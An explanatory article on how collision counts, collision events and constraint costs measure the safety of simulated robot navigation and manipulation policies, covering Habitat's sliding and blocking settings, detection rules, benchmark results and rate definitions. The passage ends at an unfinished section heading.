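# Collision counts and constraint costs as safety metrics for robot navigation and manipulation

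## What collision counts and constraint costs measure

Collision counts and constraint costs are two common ways to quantify the safety of a simulated robot. A collision count records how often the robot touched something it should have avoided. A constraint cost is a running total of penalty points for unsafe behaviour, which the test's designer keeps separate from the reward for doing the task. Researchers use these numbers to compare control policies, the programs (now mostly neural networks) that turn sensor readings into movements, and they treat the policy with the lower number as safer. They do this in navigation, where a robot travels through a building; constrained reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error under a safety limit; and manipulation, where a robot arm handles objects.

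### An errand with two mishaps

A well-known example in AI safety shows why one would count collisions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase, because its objective attaches no value to the vase. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that anyone giving such an order would also expect the robot to avoid scratching furniture or bumping into people without being told.

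In an invented household example, a wheeled robot with one arm has to carry a box from the hallway through a doorway to the kitchen table. In the doorway, its side rubs lightly along the wall for twelve control steps in a row (a control step is the short interval for which the policy issues one command). In the kitchen, its elbow touches a vase on a shelf for one step, and the vase falls and breaks. The robot then puts the box in the right place on the table and stops.

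The usual measure of task success does not record collisions or constraint violations. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended counting a navigation run as a success if the robot is close enough to the goal when it signals that it has finished, by default within twice its own body width. They listed the "number of infractions", such as contact with obstacles, only as an optional extra measure. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still defines success as stopping within a set distance of the goal, typically 3 metres. Anderson's group also proposed a stricter score that gives less credit for a success if the robot takes a detour, but a robot that scrapes along a wall on the shortest route still gets the full score. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon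 Tasks* (2026), mainstream manipulation benchmarks also record the final outcome, so unsafe behaviour along the way often goes undetected.

### The terms

The errand is one *episode*, meaning one attempt at a task, from the start until the robot stops or runs out of time. A *contact* is any touch between the robot and its surroundings that the simulator or a sensor registers. The errand involves many contacts, since the wheels press on the floor throughout and the gripper has to hold the box. A *collision* is a contact that the metric's designer has chosen to treat as unwanted. In this errand, the collisions are the contacts with the wall and the vase.

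A *collision step* is one control step during which the simulator registers a collision. A *collision event* is an unbroken run of collision steps. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) reports both units for navigation, because one long scrape and many separate bumps can produce the same number of collision steps. The errand has thirteen collision steps and two collision events.

A *cost function* scores each step for unsafe behaviour, separately from the reward. The simplest kind, an *indicator cost*, is 1 for a step with any violation and 0 otherwise. If the designer lists both walls and vases as things to avoid, the errand's indicator costs add up to 13. The *cost budget*, or cost limit, is the total allowed per episode, usually as an average. The errand's total is well within a budget of 25.

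Some metrics ignore light contact by recording a violation only when force, displacement, tilt or another signal exceeds a *threshold*. *Severity* is how bad a violation is, for example how far a force exceeds its threshold. A yes-or-no verdict omits severity. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that under a limit of 200 newtons, such a verdict treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as an impact of 500 newtons. *Damage* is lasting harm to an object, the robot or a living being, as distinct from the contact that may cause it. An *unsafe success* is an episode that reaches the goal with at least one violation on the way.

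The two mishaps look quite different depending on which of these quantities one reads:

| Quantity | Rub along the wall | Touch on the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Collision steps | 12 | 1 |
| Collision events | 1 | 1 |
| Summed indicator cost | 12 | 1 |
| Peak force applied by the robot | 6 newtons | 3 newtons |
| Movement of the object touched | none | from shelf to floor |
| Damage | none | vase broken |

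Suppose a robot rubs harmlessly against one object and breaks a vase in a separate contact. If each time step in contact counts as a collision, the rub can score twelve times as high as the broken vase. If each contact counts once, the two score the same. The robot's own force can also be misleading, because it can be higher in the harmless rub.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the cost into the problem that the robot has to solve. The starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions taken one after another: at each step the robot is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one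 or more cost functions and a limit on each. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the Safety Gym test suite, trace the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and call it the de facto standard. With all safety requirements folded into a single cost, their version reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

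Here π is the policy, τ an episode that the policy produces, r the reward and c the cost at step t, T the last step, and d the cost budget. 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over many episodes. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the summed cost, on average, at or below d. When c is an indicator cost, the sum is the number of unsafe steps, and an average episode may contain at most d of them. If the designer assigns a cost only to collisions, the constraint cost is a collision count with a limit of d on average.

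OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains why subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every collision may not make a robot safe. Its example is a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays for each crash. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving remains profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the penalty until the car meets it. *Safety Gym* adds that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. Too small a penalty leaves the robot unsafe, and too large a one may keep it from learning anything. Even with a constraint, the designer must still decide what to include in the cost function c. For example, if c doesn't include breaking a vase, the robot can break one without incurring any cost, whatever the limit d is.

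Both the reward and the cost in the formula are necessary. A robot that never leaves the hallway has a summed cost of zero, and only its low reward shows that it failed. *SafeStage* (2026), a manipulation benchmark, similarly warns that a policy can keep its violation rate low by rarely acting or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task.

The constraint also limits only the average cost per episode. Nine episodes without collisions and one with 200 collision steps average 20, which satisfies a budget of 25. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as statistical because the formulation does not prohibit any individual violation. Stricter versions exist, such as a limit on the probability of a high total or a separate limit at every step, but Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call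 the bound on expected summed cost the most widely adopted approach. Their formula discounts later costs, so a late collision counts less than an early one. But they report the undiscounted total, averaged over 128 test episodes, and call a policy safe when that average is below 25.

### Where the counts appear

In navigation benchmarks, the collision count describes finished runs. The robot, usually a simulated body with a camera, has to reach a point, find an object or follow a spoken route. Early instruction-following tests moved it between fixed viewpoints on a graph, so it could not collide with anything. Collisions became possible when the field switched to continuous movement, but the main measures were still success, path efficiency and fidelity to the route. Leaving out collisions matters because, across six published navigation policies, Pham and his co-authors found contact in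 38.5 to 56.8% of the successful episodes under the standard simulator setting.

Constrained reinforcement learning uses the summed cost both to steer training and to evaluate the result. The tasks are simpler than household errands. Typically, a point-shaped, wheeled or legged robot crosses a cluttered area to reach a goal or pushes a box there. The cost covers more than collisions. In the benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues, which descends from Safety Gym through its successor Safety-Gymnasium, a robot can incur cost by hitting a solid obstacle, speeding, leaving the permitted region, rising above a set height or putting down a leg that it should keep off the ground. Some of these costs record only whether a breach occurred, while others grow with its size. A summed cost of 20 may therefore include no collisions, so a reader has to know the cost function before comparing that sum with a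 collision count.

Collisions are harder to count in manipulation because the arm must touch things to do its job. Many of the policies under test are vision-language-action policies, models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions, and tests usually count the episodes that contain at least one violation. *SafeManip* (2026) checks recorded runs against a list of safety properties and finds at least one breach in 29 to 42% of the runs on RoboCasa365, a large suite of simulated kitchen tasks. Fan and colleagues applied their own rules to only the successful runs on the same suite and found violations in 38 to 56% of them, depending on the policy. To exclude harmless touches, *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) records a violation only when an object other than the target moves more than 1 centimetre or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or when the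 arm presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. If the wall counts as furniture, these limits would ignore the rub in the doorway and flag the vase.

### Why counting is popular

Collisions are easy to count in simulation. A physics engine already detects contacts to stop solid bodies from passing through one another, so logging them takes almost no extra computation, and Pham's group judges that navigation papers could report contact with little overhead. Counting also requires no information about what objects are made of. Damage is harder to measure. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) note in *OopsieVerse* that most simulators do not model it, and that detailed fracture calculations require material properties that robotics simulators do not supply.

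Collision counts are also available in some form almost everywhere. If the navigation software doesn't expose its collision signal, researchers can infer contact, more crudely, by checking whether the robot stayed in place after a command to move forward.

Counts are easy to compare, which is probably their most important advantage for a research field. They need no physical units, and dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths comparable. Ray and colleagues defend their cost rate (total cost over all of training, divided by the number of steps) on this ground, and argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. They concede that a run with wild swings can have the same rate as a steady one. Their assumption that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk" is more open to dispute. It is plausible in an arena where all the obstacles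 are much alike, but it fails in the errand, where twelve of the thirteen points came from a harmless rub. Li and colleagues object to existing manipulation benchmarks on similar grounds, since a bare contact flag records the same value for a cup nudged by 2 millimetres as for a cup swept off the table.

### From contact to force to damage

Between a registered contact and a broken object lie two further steps, and each depends on facts that a count leaves out.

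The force of a contact depends on the robot's speed, the masses involved, the stiffness of the surfaces and whether the object can give way. A slow touch and a full-speed impact may each count as one collision step. Some simulators cannot provide force measurements at all. In navigation, Pham and colleagues use a collision signal that records only that the simulator cut a commanded movement short at the edge of the walkable floor, and they state that it measures the occurrence of contact, not physical harm.

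Contact force damages an object only above a threshold that differs from object to object. Balaji and colleagues model this in their simulation software. They combine the contact forces on each part of an object into a single load, weighting sudden impact and sustained pressure separately because a paper cup survives a drop better than a squeeze. A load below the part's threshold causes no damage, so a thousand light touches can leave the object intact. Above the threshold, damage grows in proportion to the excess and accumulates at each time step, so one hard knock can ruin the object. Brittle objects have a low threshold and accumulate damage quickly, while ductile objects have a high threshold and accumulate it slowly.

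The robot pushed the vase with only 3 newtons, and the vase broke when it hit the floor. A metric that covers only the robot's own contacts would have missed that impact, however precisely it measured their force. A limit on how far a bystander object may move would have detected the problem. Other harm involves hardly any force, as when a robot spills water on a laptop or sets a plastic toy on a hot stove.

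A collision count records contact, provided that the simulator detects it properly. The count can stand in for force if the robot hits things at about the same speed each time and those things are equally heavy and stiff. It can stand in for damage only if they are also about equally fragile and equally unlikely to fall. An arena of identical pillars comes close to meeting these conditions, but a furnished kitchen does not. In settings between these two, researchers can determine how well a count reflects damage only if they record force or damage alongside it.

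## Deciding what registers as a collision in navigation

The number of collisions a simulator counts depends a good deal on how it registers them. Much of the evidence comes from Habitat, a simulator from Facebook AI Research (now Meta) in which a virtual robot moves through 3D scans of real buildings. In the usual navigation set-up, Habitat checks each movement against a map of the floor, without calculating forces between the robot and the walls, and reports a collision when the map cuts the movement short.

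### Moving on a navigation mesh

The map is a *navigation mesh*, a set of polygons covering the places where the robot can stand. Habitat builds it for an upright cylinder with the robot's radius and height, so the mesh ends roughly one body radius short of each wall. If the robot from the errand were modeled this way, its side could still rub along the doorway, but its elbow couldn't touch the vase because the cylinder has no arms.

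The robot can typically turn left or right by a fixed angle, move forward 0.25 metres, or stop. Only the forward step can cause a collision, because the robot is modelled as a cylinder, which takes up the same space whichever way it faces. When the policy commands a forward step, Habitat computes the endpoint as though nothing were in the way. A filter then checks this endpoint against the mesh and, if the robot can't reach it, substitutes a point that the robot can reach.

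The `allow_sliding` setting, listed in AI Habitat's *SimulatorConfiguration*, determines which point replaces the commanded endpoint. With *sliding* on, the filter returns the closest navigable point to that endpoint that is reachable from the robot's starting position, according to AI Habitat's *habitat_sim.nav.PathFinder class*. A robot that pushes against a wall at an angle therefore moves along the wall. With sliding off, which Pham and colleagues call *blocking*, Habitat rejects the step and the robot stays at or near its starting position.

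Suppose the robot is touching a straight wall and commands a 0.25-metre step into it at a 30-degree angle. Under sliding, the robot moves about 0.22 metres along the wall, so ten such steps take it more than 2 metres. Under blocking, it doesn't move, and if the policy keeps commanding the same step, the robot stays pressed against the same spot until the episode ends.

### Two rules for detecting a collision

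Habitat's own rule compares how far the robot wanted to move with how far the mesh let it move. If p is the starting position, p* the commanded endpoint and p′ the endpoint after the filter, the step is a collision when

$$\|p' - p\|^2 + 10^{-5} < \|p^{*} - p\|^2$$

This check is a few lines in Meta's *object_controls.py*, part of Habitat's source code. The small constant absorbs rounding errors. For a step of 0.25 metres, it allows a shortfall of only about 0.02 millimetres, so even a slight graze counts the same as a head-on impact. According to a comment in the code, the rule compares distances instead of checking whether the filter changed the endpoint because the filter also moves the endpoint on stairs, even when the robot has hit nothing.

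Pham's group also reproduced the cruder check that some instruction-following programs use when they have no access to this flag. It registers a collision when the robot commanded a forward step and its position changed by less than 0.0001 metres:

$$\|p_{t+1} - p_t\| < 10^{-4}\ \text{m}$$

In the wall example, the two rules agree under blocking, because the robot does not move. Under sliding, the mesh rule registers a collision at every step, since 0.22 metres is less than 0.25, but the displacement rule registers none in more than 2 metres of scraping.

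The mesh rule can miss collisions when the mesh is incomplete or missing. Meta's *simulator.py* recomputes the mesh when the stored one doesn't fit the robot's radius and height. According to a comment in the code, the recomputed mesh leaves out static objects. Widening the robot may therefore leave collisions uncounted if they involve furniture that was added to the scan as separate objects. If the program can neither find nor compute a mesh, it prints a warning and continues without collision checking, so the robot can drive through walls and still have a collision count of zero.

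### How earlier challenges treated contact

The first Habitat Challenge, in 2019, left sliding on. Agents had to reach a given coordinate in a building they had never seen, a task known as PointGoal navigation or PointNav. Sliding is the default in several simulators and is common in video games, where it makes characters easier to steer. The challenge used success weighted by path length (SPL), the score from Anderson's group, which penalises detours. Habitat measured each step as a straight line between the robot's start and end positions, so a slide around a corner counted as a line through the wall. Trained policies could exploit this, and some recorded paths shorter than the shortest possible route.

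Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether results from this simulator held on a real robot. They placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre lab room, scanned three layouts and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine navigation policies then attempted the same routes in the simulator and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, for a total of 810 runs. The researchers capped collisions at 40 per episode to protect the robot, having found that a robot that exceeded this number was usually stuck.

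They calculated the correlation between simulated and real scores across the nine policies. A correlation of 1 means that the simulator predicts the differences between policies perfectly, and 0 means that it predicts none of them. With the 2019 challenge settings, the correlation for success rate was 0.18. Eight of the nine policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation for SPL was 0.603, but 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order on the robot.

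The group then tested sliding on and off at eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. Simulation with sliding off and no noise predicted reality best, with correlations of 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and with 5 reversed pairs instead of 9. One policy, which had trained with sliding and estimated depth from ordinary camera images, scored an SPL of 0.80 in the simulated lab with sliding, 0.44 without it, and 0.58 on the real robot.

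These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and room for which they report the improvement. Their measurements also don't fully support their statement that policies exploiting sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". Among the policies that used only colour images, the one trained with sliding did best on the robot, with an SPL of 0.61 against 0.33 and 0.44 for the two trained without it. Those two had also trained with noisy movement, so sliding may not explain the difference. The study still gives a good reason to switch sliding off when testing, but it is weaker evidence about collision counts, because the correlations cover only success and path efficiency.

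The organisers followed this advice in the next edition. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020) lists the removal of sliding among the changes to the PointNav task and explains that a real robot's bump sensors make it stop on contact. The winning team reached the goal in 28% of episodes. That figure does not isolate the effect of removing sliding, because the organisers also removed the perfect position sensor and added noise to movement and vision.

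The 2020 score still had no term for collisions. Blocking penalized contact only indirectly, because a robot that couldn't get off a wall ran out of steps. A robot that bumped into the wall ten times before turning away lost almost no score, since a rejected step adds no length to the path and SPL ignores time. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) came closer to scoring contact directly. It kept sliding disabled and counted an episode with more than 40 collisions as a failure, so a run with up to 40 could still succeed.

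The *Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)* (2019), by contrast, allowed and even encouraged the robot to push aside objects that blocked its way. It used iGibson, a Stanford simulator with movable objects and a physics engine. *Benchmarking Augmentation Methods for Learning Robust Navigation Agents* (2021), by the winners of the 2021 iGibson Challenge, points out that ordinary PointNav assumes a static environment, whereas homes contain people, pets and small obstacles that move.

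The rules of Stanford Vision and Learning Lab's *iGibson Challenge 2022* (2022) show how much the treatment of contact can depend on the task. In the interactive task, the robot was allowed to collide with anything. To balance a short route against little disturbance, the organisers based half of the score on path efficiency, while the other half fell with the mass the robot displaced and the force it applied beyond what was necessary. A count of contacts would have penalised the robot for nudging a shoe out of the way, even though this was part of the task.

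In the social task of the same challenge, the robot had to move among simulated pedestrians who wouldn't yield to it. Coming within 0.3 metres of one ended the episode. Half of the score was the share of time steps in which the robot stayed at least 0.5 metres from every pedestrian. The other half rewarded speed, because under SPL a robot could get full marks by waiting for everyone to leave before moving. The published rules mention no penalty for touching a wall or a table in this task. A collision count is nearly useless for comparing robots under these rules, because each episode can include at most one collision with a pedestrian.

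SEANavBench is another benchmark for navigation among people, and its *Benchmark Results* reports groups of measures for safety, efficiency and social behaviour instead of a single ranking number. This avoids a problem with the iGibson average, in which a robot's speed could make up for some intrusion on people's space.

Collisions received little attention in vision-and-language navigation, in which the robot follows a written route description. *Safe-VLN* (2023) claims to be the first to classify collisions in the continuous version of this task, dividing them into waypoint, navigation and dynamic collisions. Its main aim was to improve avoidance, and it proposes a method for avoiding all three types. Until VLN-SAFE in October 2026, it was unclear how much contact published policies make on the standard tests and how much that depends on the simulator's settings.

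### VLN-SAFE: the same policies with and without sliding

Pham and colleagues measured unsafe successes on the VLN-SAFE benchmark by running six published policies without retraining them. Seq2Seq and CMA are recurrent neural networks from 2020, StreamVLN and OmniNav are vision-language-action policies, and ETPNav and ETP-R1 plan over a graph of places they build as they go. The main test was R2R-CE, a set of written routes through scanned buildings, with 1,839 episodes in buildings the policies had not seen in training. The usual 3-metre rule determined success, and an episode failed if the robot took 500 actions without stopping.

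Each policy attempted the same episodes in the same order under both settings. The table gives percentages, with contact determined by the mesh rule. The last column shows the percentage of episodes with contact under sliding in which the displacement rule missed the contact.

| Policy | Success: sliding | Success: blocking | Successes with contact: sliding | Successes with contact: blocking | Contact episodes missed by the displacement rule |
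|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 77.7 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 31.8 | 85.0 |
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 31.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 87.6 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 17.6 | 80.3 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 12.1 | 40.9 | 23.3 | 83.9 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 10.4 | 41.5 | 20.9 | 85.4 |

Under sliding, the standard setting, OmniNav had the highest success rate and the highest share of unsafe successes. The newer policies' successes were generally no safer than those of the two policies from 2020. In a typical unsafe success, the robot first hit something 32 to 46% of the way through the episode, well before the last few steps to the goal. On RxR-CE, a second test with longer routes and a different robot body, almost four in five of the two graph-based planners' successes included contact.

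Blocking lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points on R2R-CE. OmniNav lost more than half of its successes and dropped from first place to third. On RxR-CE, the two planners' success rates fell by 34.6 and 39.5 points. Few readers could have corrected for this, because only three of the papers Pham's group surveyed state which setting they used.

The drop shows how much these particular policies depended on sliding in this test. ETPNav has a routine that retries a blocked step in other directions, but the researchers disabled it in all runs to compare the policies on equal terms. ETPNav's performance might have dropped less with the routine enabled.

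The share of successes with contact fell under blocking for every policy except ETP-R1, but this doesn't show that the policies became safer, because many of the runs with contact had turned into failures. Between 44 and 91% of the successes with contact under sliding failed under blocking, compared with 11 to 42% of the successes without contact. For StreamVLN, the share of successes with contact fell from 38.5 to 17.6%, but successes without contact also fell, from 34.4 to 22.8% of all episodes. The average share of actions that were collision steps rose from between 4 and 8% under sliding to between 14 and 62% under blocking, mainly because robots kept pressing against the same obstacle.

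The detection rule mattered just as much. With sliding on, the displacement rule classified 77.7 to 87.6% of the episodes with contact as clean. It would have put ETP-R1's share of unsafe successes at 6.4% instead of 41.7%. A paper that uses this rule with sliding on may therefore report a very low collision rate for a robot that regularly scrapes along walls. The rule is still useful for detecting stuck robots, and Pham and colleagues use it to record a stuck event after five forward commands in a row without movement.

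### The collision guard, and why its two counts disagree

Pham's group also tested which signals predicted a collision within the robot's next three actions. They measured each signal by the probability that it ranked a risky decision, meaning one followed by such a collision, above a safe one, where chance is 0.5. The policies' own scores for their options ranged from 0.30 to 0.67 on this measure. Distance measurements from depth cameras reached 0.76 to 0.83, and a record of where the robot had already failed to move reached 0.86 to 0.98. Choosing a different option from the policy's list would rarely have helped, because a safe option with a similar score was available in at most 4% of the risky decisions.

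They therefore built a guard that works outside the policy and needs no training. It checks every forward step before the simulator carries it out, and it stops the step in either of two cases:

- The robot is at a position and heading from which an earlier forward step moved it less than 1 centimetre.
- The depth image shows that the step would leave less than 5 centimetres between the robot and the nearest surface.

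After blocking a step, the guard looks for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees to either side, that gives a clear path two steps long. It makes the turn, takes one forward step (which must pass the same checks) and returns control to the policy. If the policy had already planned to stop, the guard lets it stop. To avoid trapping the robot in a narrow space, the guard also lets steps through after three depth warnings in a row or twelve in an episode.

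The researchers tested the guard on five of the six policies under blocking. The counts below are averages per episode on R2R-CE.

| Policy | Success without guard (%) | Success with guard (%) | Collision steps without guard | Collision steps with guard | Collision events without guard | Collision events with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5 | 57.4 | 18.1 | 3.2 | 2.60 | 2.65 |
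| ETPNav | 41.5 | 52.2 | 21.1 | 3.0 | 2.15 | 2.51 |
| OmniNav | 31.4 | 60.7 | 18.7 | 7.1 | 3.36 | 6.27 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7 | 50.1 | 201.5 | 6.8 | 46.78 | 6.29 |
| CMA | 12.1 | 24.7 | 299.8 | 6.3 | 3.63 | 5.78 |

Collision steps fell by 62 to 98%, and success rose by 6.9 to 29.3 points. Most of the added successes came from episodes where the robot had previously been stuck. But collision events rose for ETPNav, OmniNav and CMA and hardly changed for ETP-R1.

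For example, CMA's average collision event lasted about 83 steps without the guard, as the robot pushed at one obstacle again and again, but barely more than one step with it. With the guard, the robot touched the obstacle, turned, moved forward and often touched something else, so one long press became several brief contacts. Between 51 and 71% of the remaining events took place within 12 actions of another. When Pham and colleagues merged these nearby events, every policy had fewer events with the guard than without it. StreamVLN's events were already short, about four steps on average, which is probably why its event count fell too.

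Collision steps can fall sharply without any increase in collision-free episodes. When ETP-R1 ran with only the memory of failed steps, without the depth check, collision steps fell from 18.1 to 4.4 per episode and success rose by about seven points, almost exactly as with the full guard. But the share of episodes that succeeded without any contact stayed at 29.1%, because the robot has to hit an obstacle before it can remember it. The depth check alone raised that share to 39.2%, although it left 13.2 collision steps per episode. Comparing only collision steps would therefore favor the memory, even though the depth check is better at preventing first contact.

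With sliding on, the guard removed 58 to 88% of collision steps and raised collision-free successes by 4.1 to 12.4 points. Overall success rates barely changed. There was less to gain because a sliding robot rarely gets stuck.

The guard falls well short of an ideal predictor. ETP-R1 achieved collision-free success in 39.2% of episodes with the ordinary guard, and in 61.3% when the guard used the navigation mesh itself instead of the depth image and the memory. Some edges of the mesh have no visible surface, so a camera cannot detect them. About half of the remaining collision steps occurred when the guard's own escape step met such an edge. Some of those edges might not be obstacles for a physical robot, but nobody has tested the guard on a physical robot.

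Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the mesh flag doesn't indicate force, speed, damage or the kind of obstacle, and that it can't register people or objects missing from the mesh.

### What to state with a collision count

Pham and colleagues ask for three additions to navigation papers: the sliding setting, the share of successes with contact according to the simulator's own flag, and collision steps together with collision events. The code and the older challenges suggest a few more. A reader needs the following settings to interpret a published count:

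- The detection rule and its tolerance. A mesh flag, a lack of movement and a contact in a physics engine are different measurements.
- Whether the robot slides or stops on contact, both in training and in testing. The setting moved success by up to 39.5 points in VLN-SAFE.
- The robot's radius and height. When the organisers of the 2020 Habitat Challenge made the robot wider, many of the 2019 routes became impassable.
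- What the robot can collide with, including whether the mesh contains the furniture and whether moving people are present.
- What happens after a collision. The episode may continue, end at once or end after a set number of collisions, and a count from one arrangement says little about another.
- The length of a forward step and the maximum number of steps. Halving the step length roughly doubles the number of collision steps in the same scrape along a wall.
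- Any routine outside the policy that retries, vetoes or replaces a movement, since it can change the count without any change to the policy.

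## Choosing the unit of the count and reporting it with task success

Researchers can get very different collision figures from the same contact log, depending on whether they count time steps in contact or episodes with at least one contact. The choice of unit can also change which policy looks safest.

### Three episodes in six units

Consider three invented episodes, each of which lasts 200 control steps (20 seconds), covers 10 metres and ends at the goal. In episode A, the robot scrapes along a wall for 40 consecutive steps. In B, it taps five chairs at different times, for one step each. In C, it hits a cabinet hard for a single step.

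| Unit | A: one long scrape | B: five taps | C: one hard hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision steps | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Collision events | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Any collision in the episode (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of time in contact | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Events per metre | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Events per hour | 180 | 900 | 180 |

Counting collision steps makes C the safest episode and A the worst, while counting events makes B the worst and leaves A and C tied. The yes-or-no flag is the same for all three. None of the six units ranks C alone as the worst, although its hard hit is probably the most likely to break something.

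Collision steps and time in contact help find robots that scrape or get stuck. The number of collision events measures how often the robot failed to avoid something. The episode flag, averaged over many runs, gives the share of episodes with at least one collision, which may be what an owner most wants to know. But it leaves out everything after the first collision, and it rises with the length of the route. If a robot has a 2% chance of a collision in each metre, independent of the other metres, about 18% of its 10-metre episodes and 45% of its 30-metre episodes will include one.

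Rates per metre or per hour adjust for different route lengths, but they also depend on the robot's distance and speed. A robot that drives half as fast, with the same risk per metre, has half as many collisions per hour but the same number per errand. If the robot in C had travelled only 2 metres, its rate would be 0.5 events per metre, the same as in B.

There are also two ways to average a rate. Taking the mean of the episode rates gives every episode equal weight, while pooling all the steps gives longer episodes more weight. If one episode has 10 collision steps out of 20 and another has none out of 380, the mean of the episode rates is 25% and the pooled rate is 2.5%.

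The term "collision rate" can refer to rates with different denominators. *MUSON* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a lowest "collision rate" of 0.0609 per decision for models that choose a movement from a single camera image. If each decision carried this risk independently, about 71% of 20-decision episodes would contain a collision. Real decisions are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why comparing the 6% with a per-episode rate would be misleading.

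### How three navigation benchmarks define their rates

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HA-VLN 2.0*, test robots that follow written directions through buildings with moving people. They use two collision measures:

$$\mathrm{TCR}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(c_i-|A_i|\right),\qquad \mathrm{CR}=\frac{1}{\beta L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\min\left(c_i-|A_i|,\,1\right)$$

Here L is the number of episodes, and c_i is the number of collision steps within 1 metre of a person in episode i. The allowance |A_i| is the number of human activities that the robot is bound to meet on the reference route, and β is the fraction of instructions that people affect. The total collision rate (TCR) is therefore an average number of collision steps, and the collision rate (CR) is close to an episode flag. With no allowance and β equal to 1, episodes A, B and C have a TCR of 15.3 and a CR of 1. As printed, neither formula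 has a floor at zero, so an episode with fewer collision steps than its allowance would lower the total.

The division by β can make CR higher than the share of all episodes that had a collision. In the version of the benchmark where robots jump between fixed viewpoints, a policy called Airbert has a CR of 0.83. If β is 0.355, the share of routes that physically cross a person's movement, then about 29% of Airbert's episodes had a collision.

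The two measures can rank policies differently. When both were trained without people and tested with them, HA-VLN-VL had a lower TCR than BEVBert on the test routes (3.38 against 4.39) but a higher CR (0.58 against 0.54). A change in training can also lower one measure without lowering the other. When Dong and colleagues added simulated occlusions to the training of another policy, its TCR dropped from 28.33 to 9.23, while its CR went from 0.69 to 0.72. The robot spent far fewer steps in collision, but about as many episodes included a collision.

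Their test of step length shows how much a step count can depend on the length of the step. They checked for collisions only at the end of each forward step and varied its length for BEVBert. When the step grew from 0.10 to 0.25 metres, TCR fell from 12.60 to 4.71, while CR hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.55. With 1-metre steps, TCR was 0.63 and CR 0.26, partly because the robot could jump past a person between two checks. When the researchers checked every 0.25 metres within the 1-metre step, TCR rose to 26.97 and CR to 0.94, and almost no episode succeeded. Some of that increase reflects different behaviour, since the simulator sends a robot back to its previous position after a collision. Even so, the low count with 1-metre steps clearly did not show that the robot was driving carefully.

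Loh, Bednarz and colleagues (2024), in *AdaVLN*, measure time instead:

$$\mathrm{NC}=\frac{\text{time in collision}}{\text{total navigation time}}$$

They calculate this "navigation collisions" ratio separately for people and fixed obstacles. In nine short episodes, a small wheeled robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini spent an average of 63% of its time in collision with walls and furniture and 1% with people. The robot had no command for reversing and could hardly get away once it had driven into a wall, so the 63% largely measures how long it stayed stuck. Contact with people was brief because, as Loh and colleagues point out, the people kept walking. But such contact occurred in four of the nine episodes, so the 1% average makes a fairly common event look negligible.

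The work on humanoid navigation by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TANGO*, uses a different unit in simulation from the one it uses on the physical robot. With n_e for the number of collisions in episode e and N for the number of episodes, the two are:

$$\text{episode collision rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[n_e\ge 1],\qquad \text{mean collisions}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} n_e$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For episodes A, B and C, the episode rate is 100% and the mean is 2.33 events per episode. In simulated rooms with extra obstacles, TANGO collided in 9.90% of episodes, compared with 15.81% for the strongest baseline. On the physical robot, TANGO averaged 0.40 collisions per trial on routes of about 10 metres, compared with 1.40 for the baseline. On routes of about 30 metres, TANGO averaged 1.07 and the baseline 3.47.

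TANGO's collision count per trial nearly tripled on the longer routes, but so did the distance. Dividing by the nominal route length gives about 4.0 collisions per 100 metres on the short routes and 3.6 on the long ones. The longer trials therefore seem to have been no more dangerous per metre, although these figures are rough because a robot that failed may not have travelled the whole route.

### Why the count needs the success rate beside it

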